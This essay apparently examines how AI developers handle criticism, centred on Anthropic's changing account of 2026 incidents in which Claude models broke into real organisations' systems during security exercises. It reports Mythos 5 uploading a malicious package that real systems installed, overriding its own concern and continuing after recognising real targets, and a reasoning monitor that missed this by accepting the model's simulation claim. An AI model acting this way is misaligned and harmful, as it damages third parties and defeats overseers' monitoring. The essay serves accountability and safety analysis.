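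METR published both reviews, one of the version of Anthropic's report it received on February 11, 2026, and one of the version it received on March 3, and explains the main differences between the reviews in an appendix. It recommends that readers use the first, because it concerns the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. That makes sense for readers judging how far to trust Anthropic's next report before outsiders have corrected it, but the second is better for deciding what to believe about Opus 4.6.

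METR did the same in May for Anthropic's argument about automated research. In both cases, it reviewed the revised text before publication. METR said it expected Anthropic's public report to include the same changes in substance, though perhaps not word for word, and promised another review if the published text differed enough to affect its opinion.

Both of METR's announcements still describe the revised reports as forthcoming, so they don't establish whether Anthropic published the revisions it had promised. The lack of a further review doesn't settle this either, because METR would have had no reason to write one whether the revisions appeared as planned or never appeared. Anyone who tells the public that a correction is coming should later report whether it was published. Anthropic could put a date and a list of changes on each public report, and METR could add a line to its announcement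 once it had checked the revisions.

### Anthropic's letter to Congress

In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.)

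On August 10, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic replied on August 24. In criticism reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode quotes Anthropic's reply as saying that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin adds that Anthropic later backed away from this explanation.

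Anthropic gave a different account within a week. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned towards the conclusion that suited them, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that Claude's actions were misaligned, and that the company should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

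#### What changed Anthropic's mind

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took these statements at face value.

Anthropic then tested this explanation. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but usually didn't while working on the task.

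Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time either way. If the model had gone ahead because of an honest mistake about the simulation, correcting the mistake should have made it stop more often. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

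These results are a good reason to abandon the July claim, but they explain the letter less well. According to Casar (2026), the letter described such experiments but gave few results, so Anthropic was already testing the explanation when it wrote to Congress. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, has since said publicly that the statement was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding. The people who wrote the letter probably either had not checked that sentence with the people studying the transcripts or had preferred the older, more comfortable account.

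Casar's complaint about the letter is dated September 2, so it can't have prompted the account Anthropic published on August 31. Other criticism may have hastened the retreat from the letter, but Anthropic's explanation seems to have changed mainly because of its own experiments.

The disputed sentence is easier to defend as a literal statement than as an answer to Congress. To a specialist, "misaligned goals" would mean roughly goals beyond the assigned task, and in September Anthropic still found no sign that the models had any. But a member of Congress would reasonably have taken the sentence to mean that the set-up was at fault and the models had behaved well. Before sending a sentence like this, a developer should ask someone outside the field what they think it means.

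A careful reader could also have challenged the July claim without internal data. Anthropic reported in its post that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but never stopped for that reason. It also reported that Mythos 5 at one point called publishing the package "NOT okay", then reasoned its way out of that concern.

#### How good was the correction?

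The September assessment does most of what a correction should do. Anthropic states its old claim, explains why it was too strong, and describes the weaknesses of each method it used to reach its new claim. It admits that it found no single cause for the biased reasoning and has not studied the fourth incident disclosed in the document as closely as the others. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can test its reading of the most serious case.

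It weakened a second reassurance. In July, Anthropic had drawn some optimism from its newest model stopping once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that incident, the model kept attacking in most of the runs, so the good outcome may have been luck.

A correction also has to reach the people who read the original. Members of Congress who received the letter may never open a long technical assessment, so Anthropic should write to them again. It should also add a prominent note to the July post. The note it added on August 3 only corrected the name of a test in OpenAI's incident. That error would have misled hardly anybody, but the claim about alignment was the main thing many readers would have remembered.

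### How to recognise a bad reply

The most common bad reply addresses only the weakest objection. This can be hard to notice because the answer may be excellent. Readers can catch it by listing the objections before reading the reply, then marking off those it addresses. Casar did this with Anthropic's letter and concluded that it had not fully answered most of his questions. For instance, he had asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth.

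The length of a reply doesn't show how well it answers criticism. A letter to a congressman has to cover many questions, and some of Casar's were requests for promises about future policy that a company could reasonably decline to make. A company that declines should say so, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it had a good reason for leaving a question out, had no answer or forgot.

Developers sometimes rely on evidence in their replies without explaining what it shows. Anthropic wrote in its letter that the safeguards on its released models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. Anthropic's later tests largely supported the claim, since the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. But a different safeguard in Claude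 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked only two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's one-line assurance left out this failure, the most important finding for anyone who relies on such monitors.

Unannounced edits are harder to catch, so a critic should save a dated copy of any page before criticising it. If the disputed sentence later disappears without notice, the critic can publish the two versions side by side. Even if the developer meant no harm, such an edit makes the critic look as if they had objected to something nobody said, and it leaves earlier readers with the wrong version.

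Attacks on a critic's motives are the easiest non-answers to recognise. A company that replies only that a researcher sells security audits has not answered any of her objections. It can test a draft reply by deleting every sentence about the critic and checking whether the rest answers her objections.

A polite reply can also change the subject. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done that worried him, including the letter to Congress, and asked what sort of company it was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as holding back its Mythos models for months. This was a fair answer to a question about the company's character, but it would have been a poor answer to whether the letter was accurate, because a company can make such sacrifices and still mislead Congress.

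But Amodei also said that Calvin's criticism was made in good faith and that some of his examples were mistakes on Anthropic's part. Mowshowitz reads him as agreeing that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including the letter. That concession would have been more useful if Amodei had said what was wrong with the letter and who would check the next one.

### Does harsh criticism punish openness?

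A long safety case gives critics more to attack than a two-page one, and it takes more work to produce. According to the talk summary in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. The report was 60 pages long, and critics could then use those pages against the company.

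Openness about mistakes carries the same risk. In its August 31 post, Anthropic volunteered that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic told them, and a competitor with a worse record could avoid the embarrassment by saying nothing.

So far, though, there is little sign that criticism has deterred the developers who publish most. Anthropic released the pilot report with two critical reviews, then committed to writing more. It said that drafting the report and working with its reviewers had led it to revise its account of the threats substantially, and had supported changes to how it trains its models. Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company as large as Anthropic weren't harshly criticised almost every day.

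This evidence is incomplete because a company that decided not to publish for fear of criticism would be unlikely to announce the decision. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually careful about safety, so it has more to gain from publishing than most of its competitors do.

Openness can also spread from one company to another. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. On August 26, OpenAI published a full technical report on its incident. Casar then put pressure on Anthropic, which had published less, by asking it to commit to a report of comparable depth.

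Yet Casar also told OpenAI its response was insufficient, and sent both companies the same sentence about their "unwillingness" to provide information. He may well have been right about both, since neither had given him the logs he asked for. But a company that publishes a full report will see less reason to publish the next one if it gets the same verdict as a company that has only promised further work.

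Critics can avoid discouraging disclosure without going easier on errors. They should compare a document with what other developers have published on the same question, and criticise a missing report at least as severely as a flawed one. They should also judge a model's safety separately from how honestly the developer described it. A developer that admits to a serious problem may deserve harsh criticism for the problem and credit for admitting it.

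Critics should also correct the record. If the company behind M adds simulated employees to its test but the researcher leaves her old letter online unchanged, people will keep citing a fault that no longer exists, and the company will have gained little by fixing it. She should add a dated note to the letter saying what the company changed and whether that answers her objection.
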